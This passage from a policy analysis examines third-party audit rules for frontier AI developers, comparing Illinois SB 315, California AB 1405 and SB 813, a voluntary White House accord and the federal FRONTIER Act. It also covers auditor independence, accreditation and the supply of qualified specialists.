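Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. From January 2028, each developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest.

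The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which neither METR nor Apollo had at OpenAI. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods, name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, which the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency may read. The public gets a high-level summary.

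The Illinois auditor, unlike the one on California's register, has an official reader other than her client. This should discourage the most obvious omissions, if someone in those offices can recognise a report that lacks substance.

The main weakness is that each developer writes the framework it is audited against. If a developer promised that two outside groups would test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and then used only one group for one model, its auditor would have to report a deviation. A competitor that promised "appropriate testing" could do less and still get a clean report. The law limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must address, but an audit of compliance still gives developers a reason to promise less.

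The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose 0.015% of it to a $3 million penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, perhaps because they expect its audits to cost them little or want their competitors to follow the same rules.

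Separately from the audit, large developers must give staff an anonymous process for reporting concerns and must send their officers and directors a summary every quarter. Asking for these summaries could help auditors a good deal, because they may describe problems that nobody had put in the framework documents.

| | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
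| Who judges the auditor's competence? | Mainly the auditor itself | The state agency, using published criteria | The law sets requirements, and the developer does the hiring |
| Who chooses and pays? | Normally the audited company | Normally the audited company, but the fee can't depend on the result | The developer |
| What is at stake for the auditor? | Its registration, if it breaks the rules | Its designation, including for doubtful competence | The lead auditor's name, since she certifies the results |
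| Who sees the findings? | The audited company | The law doesn't require publication | Two state offices, with a summary for the public |

### A voluntary accord and an unfinished federal bill

Six technology companies have also promised audits that federal law doesn't require. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so each company can presumably decide which auditor to hire, how much to pay it and what to show it. A company could dismiss a critical auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking a public promise.

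The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would combine an audit mandate like Illinois's with licensed verifiers (IVOs) like California's. According to BillTrack50's summary, large developers would need yearly audits of whether they had followed their frameworks. IVOs would also continuously assess whether very large developers' frameworks did enough to reduce catastrophic risks. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925* puts the revenue thresholds for the two groups at $50 million and $5 billion. The IVOs would need far more skill than the yearly auditors, because they would have to judge the framework itself as well as check that the company had followed it.

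The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier's warning could therefore have consequences, as honest audits did in Gujarat.

The bill is not yet law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte told a conference that he hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him, according to a Politico report (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

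The rewrite could determine whether the Illinois audits survive. Trahan's office told Saxena that the original bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. Keith (2026) explains in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* that Democrats will take control of the House in January, and with it the committee mainly responsible for the bill. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes before then.

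### Would competing auditors learn faster or cut corners?

Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, has promoted licensed private verifiers across the country. Scholl compares its plan to one that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described in 2023. He says that in both, the government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to check for it. Developers can choose to have one of these organisations certify them, and those that are certified get some protection from liability.

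Supporters think a market would improve audits faster than legislation would. In a statement from Fathom (2026), its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. Under the FRONTIER Act, competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for new legislation, and the government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable.

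Private verifiers could also pay better than governments. The British institute can't match developers' salaries, but a private firm could if its clients paid enough. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

Scholl agrees that the idea is elegant but thinks verifiers would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost. A developer that needs a certificate before a release has reason to prefer a firm that can finish in two weeks to one that needs three months. He also doubts that penalties would deter careless work. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000. Hadfield and Clark's version would at least let a private regulator penalise a developer. In Fathom's version, Scholl says, a verifier's only serious sanction would be to drop the client and lose the income.

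A supporter could reply that the government can raise the minimum, and that losing a licence would hurt a verifier far more than a fine. This is a good reply if the government can tell which verifiers are careless. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for "real-world outcomes", but catastrophes are too rare to quickly show which ones are careless. Suppose a developer's annual chance of a catastrophe is 1% with a careful verifier and 2% with a careless one, and each verifier has two clients. After ten years, about 82% of careful verifiers would have a clean record, but so would about 67% of careless ones.

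Smaller incidents could reveal careless work sooner. But if the government judged verifiers by the incidents their clients reported, verifiers would prefer clients that reported few. The government would do better to re-examine a random sample of each verifier's work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. Verifiers could then compete on accuracy as well as speed, although the government would need some of the expertise it had hoped the market would supply.

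The threat to revoke a licence is also weaker when there are few verifiers. If three firms served nine developers equally and one lost its licence, the other two would each have to take on 50% more clients. A government might prefer to forgive the offending firm, much as Scholl thinks governments protect the largest accounting firms.

### Safeguards for a market with few clients

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they "have to be careful" because they want the companies to let them back in. AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on a client if a financial or business interest would be likely to affect their judgement, and from auditing a system they helped to design. It doesn't set a numerical limit on shareholdings or revenue from one client.

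The law restricts auditors who used to work for the client more than those who want to work for it later. Someone who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit in the previous 12 months may not take part in it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Dropping the longer ban makes it easier to recruit scarce specialists, but it leaves them with a reason to stay on good terms with a likely employer.

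Limits on how much revenue an auditor can get from one client, which are meant to protect its independence, would be even harder to apply. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% of its revenue from each, above the 10–15% limits that Brundage and colleagues found in other fields. It needs seven equal clients to fall below 15% and eleven to fall below 10%. Fewer than ten developers are at the frontier. If each hired one auditor a year, at most one auditor could have seven of them as clients, so the limits would favour a near-monopoly.

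Auditors with other income can avoid this problem. A non-profit with $6 million in donations could take $1 million from one developer, and that would be only 14% of its revenue. For a consultancy as large as Accenture, a $1 million audit is a negligible share. A strict limit on this share would therefore favour large consultancies over small specialist firms. But a consultancy may hope to sell the same client other services worth much more than the audit, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron, so regulators would have to limit those services too.

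The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A common standard helps evaluators refuse bad terms, because a developer can't as easily find another evaluator who will accept them. In a September letter described by Jefferson Public Radio, more than 200 researchers and evaluators demanded that evaluators have full editorial control and that developers give several groups the same access as their own safety staff. Two groups examining the same evidence would each risk embarrassment if they missed something the other found.

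Accreditation has to test for skill separately, because good working conditions don't make an auditor skilled. When California's agency designates IVOs, it could ask applicants to examine models with planted flaws. If the pass mark were five flaws out of ten, an applicant who typically finds 60% of such flaws would pass about 83% of the time, and one who finds 30% would pass about 15% of the time. The agency would learn more from this test than from a list of qualifications, but it would need people who could plant realistic flaws and keep the answers secret.

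An AI equivalent of the PCAOB, the board that inspects US financial auditors, would keep checking AI auditors' work after accreditation. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act came close to this by giving a federal centre the power to license verifiers, review the results of their audits, refer problems for enforcement and discipline verifiers who broke the rules. California's agency can investigate complaints about registered auditors, but neither of the state's laws requires it to inspect a sample of their work.

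### How much expertise a mandate would pay for

Many of the few hundred specialists work for governments or do research, and METR and Apollo have each committed six people to a single developer. Public funding is growing, at least in Britain, but the British institute doesn't sell the yearly audits that Illinois will require. Even the FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to worry about a shortage of auditors, because their bill would require Congress's audit office to monitor the market's capacity.

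The Illinois mandate alone may not pay for many more specialists. If ten developers each bought a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit every year for $1 million, they would spend $10 million a year. Assuming a specialist costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for 25 people. High-assurance (AAL-3) audits at $5 million each would pay for 125. An audit that mostly compares a company's records with its framework could cost less than either, and accountants could do much of it. The depth of the required audit therefore affects the supply of experts at least as much as whether one is required.

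Legal requirements can also change how companies treat auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, and that assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements prevent companies from staging tests merely to reassure the public. New York's experience with hiring tools supports O'Shaughnessy's view, but its law required little more than arithmetic from auditors. Illinois requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which gives auditors more opportunity to use their skills.

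Whether Illinois auditors use that latitude will depend heavily on how the attorney general responds to the first reports. If his office accepts a report that only confirms that the right documents exist, the cheapest auditor will win most later contracts. If it asks how the auditor knew that the tests worked, developers will have to hire auditors who can explain this.
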